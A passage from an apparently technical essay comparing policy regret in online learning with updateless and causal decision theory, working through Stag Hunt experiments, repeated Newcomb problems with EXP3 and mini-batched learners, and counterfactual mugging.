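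This example shows only that the measure permits cooperation. Players who minimise it may still defect, because if both defect whatever the history, neither can gain by changing strategy and their Repeated Policy Regret is also 0. The algorithms' guarantees don't cover exact tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others.

The Stag Hunt experiments test which outcome players reach when both use the local method. Each of the two players chooses to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets a payoff of 1, and if both hunt hare, each gets 0.5. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but both players do better when they hunt stag together.

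Liu and colleagues ran the experiment 10,000 times with memory lengths of one, two and three rounds. Each run started from random strategies and lasted 100,000 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.01. They report that play reached mutual stag hunting more often, but they plot average utility and don't give a success rate.

As a baseline, suppose the players ignore history and follow the gradient of their single-round payoff. They reach mutual stag hunting only if their initial probabilities of hunting stag add up to more than 4/3, which happens in 2/9 (about 22 per cent) of uniformly random starts. The average payoff across all starts is about 0.61.

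The experiments are evidence that accounting for reactions can help players coordinate when both use the same method. They don't test the method against other kinds of opponents. A Stag Hunt is also an easier test of cooperation than a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects the other to hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare.

Liu and colleagues also show that if all players have low Repeated Policy Regret over a fixed number of rounds, repeating their sequence of strategies forever gives an approximate subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain much from a permitted change of strategy, whatever has happened so far. Like the policy equilibria, these can include both good and bad outcomes.

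### Is low regret good for the player?

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, examine whether players benefit from using low-regret algorithms against each other. They mostly consider ordinary swap regret, which is stricter than external regret.

Their main alternative to learning is commitment, in which a player chooses a fixed mixture of actions and keeps to it while the opponent learns the best reply. The highest payoff a player can get this way is its Stackelberg value. If the shop in the example offers good goods 60 per cent of the time, buying is worthwhile, so the customer learns to buy and the shop averages 0.82 per round. As the share of good goods falls towards one half, the average rises towards the Stackelberg value of 0.85. A shop with low external or swap regret averages only about 0.3.

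Brown and colleagues prove that this situation is common. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of single actions that are best replies to each other. In almost all games without one, at least one of two players with low swap regret could earn more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy, and the gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zero-sum games are an exception, because commitment in them earns no more than the value of the game. Learning isn't always best in games with a pure Nash equilibrium either, as in the shop example, where the equilibrium is shoddy goods and no purchases.

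A stricter regret guarantee can be a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret never does worse, and sometimes does better, with low external regret than with low swap regret.

A player that doesn't know the opponent's payoffs has to find the best mixture to commit to by trying different ones and waiting for the opponent to adapt. Brown and colleagues construct games in which this takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions when the opponent uses one particular algorithm of the same general type as Hedge. In the same games, it takes only polynomially many rounds against any opponent with low swap regret.

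Low swap regret also protects a player from exploitation, in the sense that an opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is necessary for this protection. If an algorithm doesn't have low swap regret, there is some game in which a strategic opponent can exceed its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

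## Does low policy regret lead to one-boxing in repeated Newcomb problems?

A learner with low policy regret one-boxes, or earns at least about as much as it would by one-boxing, when the predictor's forecasts depend on what the learner does. The predictor might extrapolate from past choices, match the current choice, or know only the learner's probability of one-boxing. The results below for these three cases follow from the definitions of the two regrets and the bounds for EXP3. As before, a full opaque box holds 10 and the clear box holds 1.

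### A predictor that extrapolates from past choices

Suppose the predictor is an adversary with memory $m$, meaning that it bases each forecast on the learner's last $m$ choices, and that it predicts the same choice again after $m$ identical choices. Over $T$ rounds, always one-boxing earns at least $10(T-m)$ and always two-boxing earns at most $T+10m$. One-boxing is therefore the better comparator in a long game, so a learner with sublinear policy regret must average nearly 10 per round or more.

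If the box is full in a share $F$ of the rounds and the learner two-boxes in a share $w$, its average payoff is $10F+w$. Since $w$ is at most 1, an average of 10 requires a full box in at least 90 per cent of rounds. Against the copying predictor, the next box is full only if the learner one-boxes now. Two-boxing in any round but the last adds 9 to the learner's policy regret, so sublinear policy regret means two-boxing in a share of rounds that tends to zero. Against the two-of-three predictor, a learner can two-box a third of the time and earn more than a constant one-boxer. Low policy regret therefore constrains the learner's earnings directly and its rate of one-boxing only indirectly.

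Plain EXP3 two-boxes in almost every round, which is the opposite of what low policy regret requires. Against the copying predictor, external regret in payoffs equals the number of rounds in which the learner one-boxed. Over a million rounds, EXP3's expected external regret is at most about 3,100 in losses, or 34,000 in payoffs, so it one-boxes in at most about 3.4 per cent of rounds on average.

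Mini-batching reverses this. In a block of 47 rounds, the first opaque box depends on the previous block, but the action the learner holds throughout the block determines the other 46. One-boxing earns 460 plus whatever is in the first opaque box, and two-boxing earns 47 plus the same amount, so one-boxing earns 413 more per block, or 8.8 more per round. EXP3's regret over the 21,300 blocks is at most about 454 in average losses, so the learner two-boxes in at most about 570 blocks.

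### A predictor that matches each choice

If the forecast always matches the choice made in the same round, one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 1. The payoff depends only on the current action, so this predictor counts as an oblivious adversary even though its forecasts are always correct. External regret and policy regret are equal, and both are 9 times the number of rounds in which the learner two-boxed. Over a million rounds, EXP3 two-boxes at most about 3,800 times.

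If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, EXP3 learns to one-box when that accuracy is above 55 per cent, the same threshold as for evidential decision theory. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that real predictors could plausibly reach significant accuracy by examining people beforehand.

 In that 2026 paper, each participant enters a facility, and the predictor examines them before they see the boxes.

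EXP3 succeeds here because it uses only the payoffs it receives. Suppose someone instead told the learner after each round what the other choice would have paid with the same box contents. A one-boxer would hear that two-boxing would have paid 11, and a two-boxer would hear that one-boxing would have paid 0. Two-boxing would look better by 1 in every round, and Hedge, using these figures, would learn to two-box and earn about 1 per round.

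A predictor can match a randomised choice only if it can foresee the random draw. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, note that most versions of Newcomb's problem assume the agent can't randomise unpredictably. For AI systems, they consider it more realistic to assume that the agent can, since someone who knows a program's source code may be able to predict its probabilities but not its draws.

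### A predictor that knows only the probability

Suppose the predictor knows the learner's current probability $p$ of one-boxing and fills the box with that probability. One-boxing then pays $10p$ on average and two-boxing pays $10p+1$, so the learner's expected payoff is

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+1)=1+9p.$$

The expected payoff rises from 1 for a learner that always two-boxes to 10 for one that always one-boxes. But at any given probability $p$ of one-boxing, two-boxing pays 1 more, so a learner that compares the two actions at its current $p$ will lower $p$, which reduces the payoff of both actions.

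EXP3 makes this mistake. It starts at $p=1/2$, where it earns an average of 5.5 per round, and its loss estimates then favour two-boxing by 1/11 per round. Its external regret in payoffs again equals the expected number of rounds in which it one-boxes. Over a million rounds, it one-boxes at most about 3.4 per cent of the time and earns an average of at most about 1.3 per round. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) contains the same criticism, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimising regret would require the policy with the lowest actual reward.

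Policy regret needs an adjustment for this predictor, because the original definition changes the learner's actions but not its algorithm. Suppose the comparator always two-boxes while the predictor keeps calculating what EXP3 would do with that history. Every loss in the history comes from two-boxing, so the calculated probability of one-boxing rises towards 1. The predictor then nearly always fills the box, and the comparator earns almost 11 per round because the predictor is predicting EXP3's choices instead of the comparator's.

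Avoiding this requires a comparator policy that the predictor can recognise, as in Nguyen-Tang and Arora's Markov games. One-boxing with constant probability $p$ then earns $1+9p$ per round, so the best comparator always one-boxes, and EXP3's policy regret is at least about 8.7 per round.

Bell and colleagues show that the difficulty extends well beyond EXP3, to reinforcement learning agents that estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest value. If such an agent keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all best given that the agent follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is always two-boxing, because an agent predicted to one-box would do better by two-boxing, getting 11. An agent that stops exploring can still settle on one-boxing, since it may never learn that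 two-boxing would give a higher payoff.

An agent can also one-box most of the time without converging. For example, an agent might play whichever action has the higher average payoff so far and try the other in 1 per cent of rounds. While it mostly one-boxes, one-boxing averages about 9.9 and its trials of two-boxing average about 10.9. Once two-boxing has the higher average, the agent switches, usually finds the box empty and gets 1. This lowers the average for two-boxing by about as much as nine trials raised it, so the agent soon switches back. Overall, it one-boxes in about 99 per cent of rounds. But if it starts by mostly two-boxing, it can keep doing so, because the box is nearly always empty when it tries one-boxing.

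Bell and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. Suppose that in a trial, a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving may do better in the trial. But once people know that these cars always drive carefully, they may cut in more often, which would make journeys longer than in the trial.

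### Holding an action as a commitment

Mini-batching changes the result if the predictor can see which action the learner is holding. In the first round of a block, the predictor knows only the probability $p$ that the base learner will choose to one-box. From the second round on, the learner's action is fixed, so its probability of one-boxing is 1 or 0, and the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly.

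For a block of $\tau$ rounds, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{one-boxing: } 10p+10(\tau-1),\qquad \text{two-boxing: } 10p+\tau.$$

One-boxing is ahead by $9\tau-10$ whatever $p$ is, so it does better even with blocks of two rounds. With blocks of 47 rounds, the difference is again 413, so the bound is the same as for the copying predictor.

If the predictor sees only the base learner's probability and not the held action, it fills the box with probability $p$ throughout the block. Two-boxing then yields 1 more in every round, and the base learner moves towards two-boxing as before. The table gives bounds on the expected share of one-boxing over a million rounds.

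| Predictor | EXP3 | Mini-batched EXP3, blocks of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the last choice | at most 3.4% | at least 97.3% |
| Matches the current choice | at least 99.6% | at least 97.4% |
| Knows the probability and sees the held action | at most 3.4% | at least 97.3% |
| Knows only the base learner's probability | at most 3.4% | at most 23.5% |

The last figure is high only because the base learner makes few decisions, and it falls as the game gets longer.

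Another approach is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues report that, in earlier work, such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest expected payoff. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a similar success for an agent that plans for the worst case among its models.

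### Single and repeated play

Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, argues for one-boxing if the problem is repeated an indefinite number of times and for two-boxing if it occurs only once. The argument builds on David Lewis's observation (1979) that a prisoner's dilemma can be described as a Newcomb problem. In Lewis's version, a prisoner who does not betray the other gets no reward, but the other receives a million dollars in an opaque box. One-boxing corresponds to cooperating, so Schmidt-Petri applies results from game theory on single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas to Newcomb's problem.

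On this view, both answers to Newcomb's problem seem plausible because Nozick does not specify whether the game is repeated. Schmidt-Petri also sees nothing mysterious in the predictor's accuracy, since the two players in a prisoner's dilemma are in symmetrical positions and will behave alike if both try to maximise their payoffs.

Policy regret supports one-boxing in repeated play only if the contents of the boxes depend on how the learner plays. If the predictor fixed the contents of every box before round 1 and no choice could alter them, always two-boxing would have no policy regret, however many rounds were played. In a single round, policy regret favours one-boxing if the box's contents match the choice and two-boxing if they are fixed, so it agrees with Schmidt-Petri about single play only when the contents are fixed.

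The analogy with the prisoner's dilemma also has a weakness, because a prisoner gains by defecting against a cooperator, while a predictor that aims only to be right gains nothing by leaving the box empty for a one-boxer.

Indefinite repetition can be modeled by giving each round a probability $\delta$ of being followed by another. Against the copying predictor, one-boxing loses 1 now and gains 10 if there is another round, so it is worthwhile when $\delta$ is above 0.1. The same calculation applies to a learner that always expects another round but discounts the next round's payoff by a factor of $\delta$.

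### Can steep discounting justify two-boxing?

Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski, two agent theory researchers, debated this question in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy argues that decision theory can't be separated from learning. An agent must learn to trust a predictor, which normally takes repeated experience. In a repeated Newcomb problem, Kosoy says, any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing because one-boxing earns the money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear, whatever physically causes it.

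The claim is too broad if it includes algorithms like EXP3, which learns to two-box against the copying predictor, but it holds for algorithms that learn how an action affects later rewards. Kosoy also recognises that a predictor that responds to probabilities is harder to learn about, because the agent can't easily discover from experience that the predictor works this way.

Demski objects that the agent may meet the predictor so rarely that it cares little about the next encounter. It would then two-box each time, while wishing it were the kind of agent that predictably one-boxes. Against the copying predictor, one-boxing is worthwhile only if the agent values the next encounter more than a tenth as much as the present one. An agent that discounts the future by 1 per cent a day would one-box if encounters were at most 229 days apart and two-box otherwise.

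Kosoy replies that this agent should two-box, because it prefers an immediate gain to a larger one later. If it could make a commitment visible to the predictor, it would, since it could then take both boxes now and still find the next one full. Demski answers that the two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and "can have regret with respect to it". Demski suggests that a suitable definition of that regret would allow a learner to one-box.

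Whether low policy regret leads to one-boxing depends on how the opaque box is filled in the first round. Suppose the agent values each round at 5 per cent of the one before, and from round 2 on the predictor predicts that the agent will repeat its previous choice. The table gives the total discounted payoffs over infinitely many rounds.

| First box | Always one-boxes | Always two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
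| Full whatever the agent does | 10.53 | 11.05 |
| Empty whatever the agent does | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Matches the agent's first choice | 10.53 | 1.05 |

If the first box is fixed, two-boxing is better by 0.53, and a two-boxer has no policy regret relative to one-boxing. If the first forecast already reflects the agent's behaviour, one-boxing is better by 9.47, and it would still be better if the agent discounted later rounds more steeply. Demski accepts that two-boxing makes sense under steep discounting if the initial forecast is random or fixed, so the disagreement is mainly about predictors that are accurate from the start.

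Kosoy doubts that an agent could know a predictor is so accurate without having learned it, perhaps by meeting many predictors. The agent would then have learned that one-boxing leads to full boxes. Kosoy is also mainly interested in agents that discount future rewards very little, since an agent that starts out knowing nothing needs time to learn. The usual definition of policy regret suits such agents because it weights every round equally.

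### The last round

Demski's next objection doesn't depend on discounting. If an agent knows it is facing its last Newcomb problem, no future reward gives it a reason to one-box. A predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty. The agent then has less reason to one-box in the round before, and the same reasoning may apply to many earlier rounds.

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?*, a forum post, describes how it undermines tit-for-tat when the number of rounds has an upper limit. A player can do better by following tit-for-tat until the last round and then defecting. Once others play this way, a player does better by defecting in the last two rounds, and so on.

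Against the copying predictor, the argument for two-boxing applies only to the last round. In round 99 of 100, one-boxing still fills the box for round 100, even if the learner plans to two-box then, so the best play is to two-box only in the last round.

The outcome differs if the predictor foresees each choice and the learner treats the box's contents as fixed. In round 100 the learner two-boxes and finds the box empty. Its choice in round 99 can't change that, so it two-boxes in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It earns 100 in all. A constant one-boxer would earn 1,000 against the same predictor, so the learner's policy regret is 900.

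A learner can have reason to keep one-boxing even if it isn't certain that the predictor copies its past choices. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to the predictor copying its last choice and $1-q$ to the predictor foreseeing its choices. If it treats the forecasts of a predictor with foresight as fixed, one-boxing in any round before the last loses 1 in that round and gains $10q$ on average in the next. It should therefore one-box in every round but the last if $q$ is above 0.1. A predictor that foresees these choices will fill the box in every round but the last.

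Policy regret avoids backward induction because it evaluates the comparator over the whole game. But a sublinear bound allows some two-boxing at the end. Against a predictor that foresees each choice, two-boxing in the last $k$ rounds adds $9k$ to policy regret. In a game of a million rounds, two-boxing in the last 1,000 adds 9,000, an average of 0.009 per round over the whole game.

### A predictor slower than the agent

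Demski was especially interested in a predictor with much less computing power than the agent. Kosoy's answer depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can learn that one-boxing for long enough fills the box, so it will converge to one-boxing. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will converge to two-boxing.

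The guarantees for policy regret are narrower than Kosoy's claim about predictors that learn, because they assume a limit on how long past choices affect the predictor. For example, they don't cover a predictor that gives every past choice equal weight, as in fictitious play, and fills the box only when most of those choices were one-boxing.

Demski imagines that the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and time to think before the first round. Kosoy objects that a much more powerful agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite, so the predictor couldn't be reliable. Demski replies that the agent could do this but has no reason to. It could instead decide early in its deliberation to one-box, while the slower predictor can still follow its reasoning. It might learn to do so by practising on smaller problems of the same kind.

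Kosoy finds this fairly reasonable and describes how an agent might learn it in a repeated game. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that is too computationally demanding for the predictor, in which case the predictor may assume the agent will defect. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. In Newcomb's problem, this means keeping its deliberation simple and one-boxing.

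The original definition of policy regret uses loss functions that depend only on actions, so it can't represent this predictor. Two learners that one-box in every round take the same actions, but the predictor may fill the boxes only for the one whose deliberation it can follow.

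## Is policy regret an updateless form of evaluation?

Policy regret and updateless decision theory both evaluate a whole course of action from the beginning, and in many repeated problems they favour the same behaviour. But the original definition of policy regret counts only the effects of the learner's actions, so it is closer to what a causal decision theorist would calculate when choosing a plan before the first round. Later definitions, in which the opponent responds to policies, are much closer to updateless evaluation.

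### Four points of comparison

| | Policy regret, original form | Updateless decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What it evaluates | Sequences of actions | Mappings from observations to actions |
| Standpoint | Hindsight, given the adversary the learner met | A prior, before any observation |
| Dependence that counts | The adversary's reactions to actions | Anything that varies with the mapping, including predictions and simulations |
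| What it asks for | An average loss close to the comparator's | The best mapping's action in every case |

Arora and colleagues define policy regret using comparators that are fixed sequences of actions, so a comparator never responds to anything it observes. An updateless agent chooses a response to every possible observation. With two actions and a coin toss before each of three rounds, there are 8 sequences of actions but 16,384 mappings from the tosses so far to actions. Richer comparators, such as the policies used in Markov games, can remove this difference.

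In the first version of Dai's theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent that receives an input chooses only its output for that input. Dai changed this in February 2010, so that the agent ranks whole mappings from inputs to outputs and chooses one. This matters when the outputs for different inputs have to be coordinated. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and both get a reward only if they pick different letters. If they choose separately, they may pick the same letter, but if both follow the mapping "A for 1, B for 2", they always succeed.

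McAllister writes the value of a mapping $f$ as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $M(f,E)$ is the probability of outcome $E$ if the agent implements $f$, and $U(E)$ is the outcome's utility. These probabilities express what the agent believes before any input arrives. Policy regret uses no such beliefs. It takes the loss functions as they turned out to be, and a bound on it has to hold for every adversary of a given kind. Morrill (2022), in a thesis on reinforcement learning, calls the regret-based standard "hindsight rationality". The two standpoints can disagree about a bet on a fair coin at favourable odds. Accepting it is right from the prior standpoint even if the bet loses, but in hindsight declining would have been better.

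Dai's agent also accounts for more kinds of dependence than policy regret does. If the agent is a program $S$ that returns $Y$ on input $X$, then every other program that runs $S$ on $X$ also receives $Y$, and any logically equivalent program returns the same output. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory uses a similar idea. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes such theories as treating the agent's choice as a logical fact that affects both the act and the predictor's forecast. Policy regret does not account for this dependence, because its loss functions take only actions as inputs.

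A sublinear bound on policy regret permits bad choices in a vanishing share of rounds and doesn't identify the right action in any particular round. Updateless decision theory does, even for a problem that occurs only once, but it requires much more of the agent. Dai's agent starts with a list of programs that might describe the world and has to work out how each would run under each output the agent could give. A mini-batched learner needs only the losses it receives and an adversary whose memory is short compared with the length of the game.

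### Repeated counterfactual mugging

Neither approach takes the present situation as given. Against the copying predictor, policy regret counts how the player's way of playing affects whether the box is filled, instead of holding the box's contents fixed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz identifies a similar intuition behind Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good the pattern is for the agent.

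Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment introduced by Nesov (2009), tests how far the resemblance goes. A reliable and honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for 100. If it lands the other way, Omega pays the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked.

In a repeated version, Omega can look at the learner's record instead of making a prediction. On heads, it asks for 100. On tails, it pays 10,000 if the learner paid every time the coin landed heads in the last $m$ rounds, so this adversary has memory $m$.

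A learner that always pays averages $\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(10{,}000)=4{,}950$ per round. One that always refuses gets the 10,000 only when the previous $m$ tosses were all tails, so it averages $5{,}000/2^m$ per round, or about 5 when $m$ is 10. Always paying therefore has much lower policy regret than always refusing.

External regret favours refusing because, with the record held fixed, each payment loses 100 and gains nothing. EXP3 therefore learns to refuse, and over 100 million rounds it pays on at most about 6 per cent of heads. Mini-batched EXP3 learns to pay, and if Omega's memory is 10, the bound for mini-batching guarantees an average of at least about 4,700 per round over a billion rounds.

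An updateless agent would pay here too, but so would a causal agent that cares about later rounds. A learner with a clean record that refuses on heads saves 100 but then misses 10,000 each time the coin lands tails in the next $m$ rounds, an average loss of $5{,}000m$. Even with $m=1$, paying is worthwhile if the chance of another round is above 2 per cent. According to LessWrong's wiki page on counterfactual mugging, Yudkowsky recommends paying in a recurring problem because it makes the 10,000 more likely next time. The page adds that causal decision theory seems to recommend paying as well.

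### A single mugging

This reason does not apply in Nesov's own version, where Omega approaches the agent only once, after the toss. The agent could not commit in advance, and it gains nothing by paying now.

Dai models the problem as a program in which the agent starts with 100. If it would pay on heads, it ends with 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails, an average of 5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with 100 either way. An ordinary Bayesian agent that saw heads would give the tails case a probability of zero. Dai's agent ignores a possible world only if nothing there depends on its choice. In the tails world, Omega predicts how the agent would respond to heads, so the agent counts that world and pays. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying has the higher average whenever that accuracy is above 50.5 per cent.

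Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing once the agent knows that the coin landed heads. *Updateless Decision Theory*, another LessWrong wiki page, notes that agents of both kinds would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Taking logical dependence into account does not by itself change the recommendation. The theory in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) represents the decision-maker as a computation and recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it still updates on what the agent observes. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, it suits problems where the payoff depends on what the agent does given its actual observations, while updateless theories also cover payoffs that depend on what the agent would do given other observations.

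Policy regret for this single round favours refusing. If the coin lands heads, the agent loses 100 by paying and nothing by refusing, and there is no later round in which Omega could react. If it lands tails, Omega asks for nothing and no action changes the payoff. To make policy regret favour paying, one would have to treat "pay if heads" as an action the agent takes before the toss, let Omega react to it, and average over the coin. These steps change both the point from which the choice is evaluated and which kind of dependence on that choice counts.

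A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma separates the two. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for 100 and then pays 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that would pay on both sides ends up with 9,900 after either toss, and one that would refuse on both gets nothing. Paying is therefore the better policy whether it is evaluated before or after the toss. Policy regret over actions still favours refusing by 100, because the action taken after heads cannot change the prediction about tails. The disagreement in this case comes only from which kind of dependence each evaluation counts.

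The updateless answer also depends on the prior. One commenter on Nesov's post proposed an opposite being, No-mega, which gives 10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If an agent must choose its response without knowing which being it will meet, paying is better only if the probability of No-mega is below about 33 per cent. A learner in a repeated game could discover which rule it faced, provided the rule stayed the same, but an agent in a single encounter must rely on the prior.

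### A plan adopted before the first round

A causal decision theorist can accept what policy regret recommends in the repeated mugging. If an agent knows the adversary's loss functions and must choose its actions for the whole game before round 1, causal decision theory recommends the sequence with the lowest total loss, including each action's effects on later losses. The best comparator in policy regret is the same sequence, as long as both are chosen from the same set. The calculation does not require the agent to act for the sake of an outcome it already knows did not happen.

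The last round supports this reading. If the comparators include every sequence of actions, the best one against the copying predictor ends with two-boxing, and the best one in the repeated mugging ends with a refusal to pay if the last toss is heads. A constant comparator still pays in that round only because it can't change its action. An updateless agent, by contrast, would pay in the last round if Omega predicted its policy instead of checking its record.

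But the causal reading depends on how we define the loss functions, which give the result of each action but not the reason for it. Suppose a predictor always predicts the current choice correctly. If the function assigns a payoff of 10 to one-boxing and 1 to two-boxing, policy regret favours one-boxing. A causal decision theorist would object that the boxes' contents are already fixed, and would write a function in which two-boxing always pays 1 more. The usual model of online learning fits the causal version, because the adversary sets each loss function before the learner draws its action.

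Causal evaluation of a plan also depends on when the agent adopts it. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that bases its forecast on a person's genes. No plan the person makes after birth can influence the forecast, so causal decision theory recommends planning to two-box. If the person could choose their genes before birth, the theory would recommend genes that lead to one-boxing. Similarly, a plan adopted at the start of round 1 cannot influence a predictor that has already inspected the learner's code, although an updateless agent would take that inspection into account.

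Some causal theories try to include such predictors by treating the policy itself as the cause. Barnett proposes a policy-based causal decision theory in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, using causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, one sets its value in the graph and works out the values of everything downstream. The forecast in Newcomb's problem is not downstream of the act. But if the graph also contains a policy that causes both the forecast and the act, setting the policy to one-boxing changes both, and the causal calculation favours one-boxing.

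Barnett's agent does not condition on the observations it makes during its life. Barnett argues that this is necessary if predictors and simulations are to count, and that it benefits an agent that has to give others reliable assurances. A theory can therefore be both causal and updateless. The difficulty is explaining what a policy is and when it exists, since it has to come before every prediction of it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* avoids the question by treating the same recommendations as "cooperating with your past self" instead of as a new theory of rational choice.

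### Replacing the actions or the algorithm

Regret can depend heavily on what the comparator replaces. One example is an adversary that copies EXP3 and sets each action's loss to its current probability. With two actions, EXP3 loses about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds against this adversary.

The original definition replaces EXP3's actions while the adversary goes on simulating EXP3, so a comparator that repeats one action loses only about 83.

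If we replace the algorithm itself with one that always plays the same action, the adversary simulates the new algorithm, computes a probability of 1 for that action and imposes a loss of 1 in every round, for a total of 10,000. Every algorithm has an expected loss of at least 5,000 when the adversary knows its true probabilities. Tossing a fair coin in every round achieves this minimum, and EXP3 does something close to that.

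| What the comparator replaces | Comparator's loss | EXP3's regret |
|---|---|---|
| The actions, with EXP3 still simulated | about 83 | about 4,900 |
| The algorithm, with one that repeats an action | 10,000 | about −5,000 |
| The algorithm, with a fair coin toss each round | 5,000 | close to 0 |

Each benchmark is sensible for a different decision. Someone running EXP3 who can override its choices without the adversary noticing could reduce the loss to about 83. A designer choosing which program to submit to this adversary could not, and could hardly improve on EXP3 at all. Dai's theory corresponds to the designer's decision, because changing what a program returns also changes what any simulation of it returns.

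The same gap appears when a predictor knows only the learner's probability of one-boxing. It does not arise in the repeated mugging, because Omega looks only at what the learner paid, and two algorithms that pay on the same occasions have the same payment record.

Defining the adversary's response as a function of the learner's policy closes the gap. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* lets the opponent's response depend on the learner's recent policies, and its benchmark evaluates each comparator policy against the response to that policy. This setup covers the copying adversary if each round is treated as an episode and EXP3's current probabilities as its policy. The adversary then responds to any policy by setting each action's loss to its probability under that policy. A comparator that always plays one action now loses 1 per round, because the adversary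 responds to the comparator's policy instead of simulating EXP3. The best fixed policy is a fair coin toss, and EXP3's policy regret is close to zero.

The same definition applies to a series of separate muggings. Let each episode consist of a toss and the learner's response, and let Omega pay 10,000 on tails if the learner's policy for that episode is to pay on heads. Omega needs no memory of earlier episodes. The value of a policy is its expected payoff over the toss, which is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so a learner that refuses in every episode has a policy regret of 4,950 per episode. Within an episode, policy regret, like updateless decision theory, evaluates policies as of before the toss and includes the payoffs that depend on Omega's prediction.

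Two differences remain. First, the learner adopts its policy before the toss and then follows it. The disputed question in Nesov's problem is whether an agent that made no such commitment should pay after seeing heads. Second, the opponent responds to the policy in each episode, not to the algorithm that will choose the later policies. An opponent that simulated the algorithm over the next 50 episodes would bring the gap back. One could treat the entire algorithm as a single policy, but then the whole game would be one episode, with no earlier ones to learn from.

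### When should an agent commit?

An agent that commits before learning anything may commit to something foolish, but if it waits, it may learn a fact that makes it unwilling to pay. Demski (2017) studies this trade-off in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* for agents that are uncertain about mathematics as well as the world.

Demski's agent uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent chooses a policy using the inductor's beliefs after a small number of steps, $f(n)$. It then runs the inductor for the full $n$ steps, and the policy maps the resulting beliefs to an action. If $f(n)=\log n$, for example, the agent commits to a policy very early but still uses what it learns afterwards.

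Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a calculation, such as whether the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. If the agent runs the inductor for only $f(n)$ steps before choosing, and these are too few to work out the digit, it chooses to pay because both results still seem possible. If it runs the inductor long enough to work out the digit first, it has no reason to pay.

Choosing early also helps with the slower predictor from Demski's debate with Kosoy, because the predictor can then adjust to the choice. The best policy may still exploit the predictor. Suppose the predictor fills the box when it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent. The agent's best policy is then to one-box only slightly more often than that, which earns about 10.05 per round if the boxes hold 10 and 1.

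Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't specify how to choose $f$. Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that an even earlier stage of the inductor could determine how to choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that extra stages leave the same trade-off between committing too early, having learned too little, and committing too late, having learned too much. Demski adds that the two errors have different consequences. An agent that commits too early may give control to beings that do not exist, while one that commits too late may lose opportunities to cooperate.

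The policy regret benchmark avoids this trade-off. Its comparator is fixed from round 1, before any observation, but is chosen in hindsight with full knowledge of the adversary, a combination no real agent can achieve. A mini-batched learner approaches the benchmark by making a new commitment before each block. This works only if earlier blocks are informative about later ones, so it doesn't help in a single counterfactual mugging.

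### Can causal reasoning support the best policy?

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist could follow the ex ante optimal policy without any earlier commitment. They define that policy as the one with the highest expected utility before the problem begins, given that the agent has it. The definition counts every forecast or simulation that varies with the policy, whether or not the policy causes it.

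One approach changes the agent's beliefs about where it is. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. If it assigns each possibility probability one half, one-boxing gains 10 in the simulation, where it causes the predictor to fill the box, and loses 1 in reality. The average advantage is 4.5, so causal decision theory recommends one-boxing.

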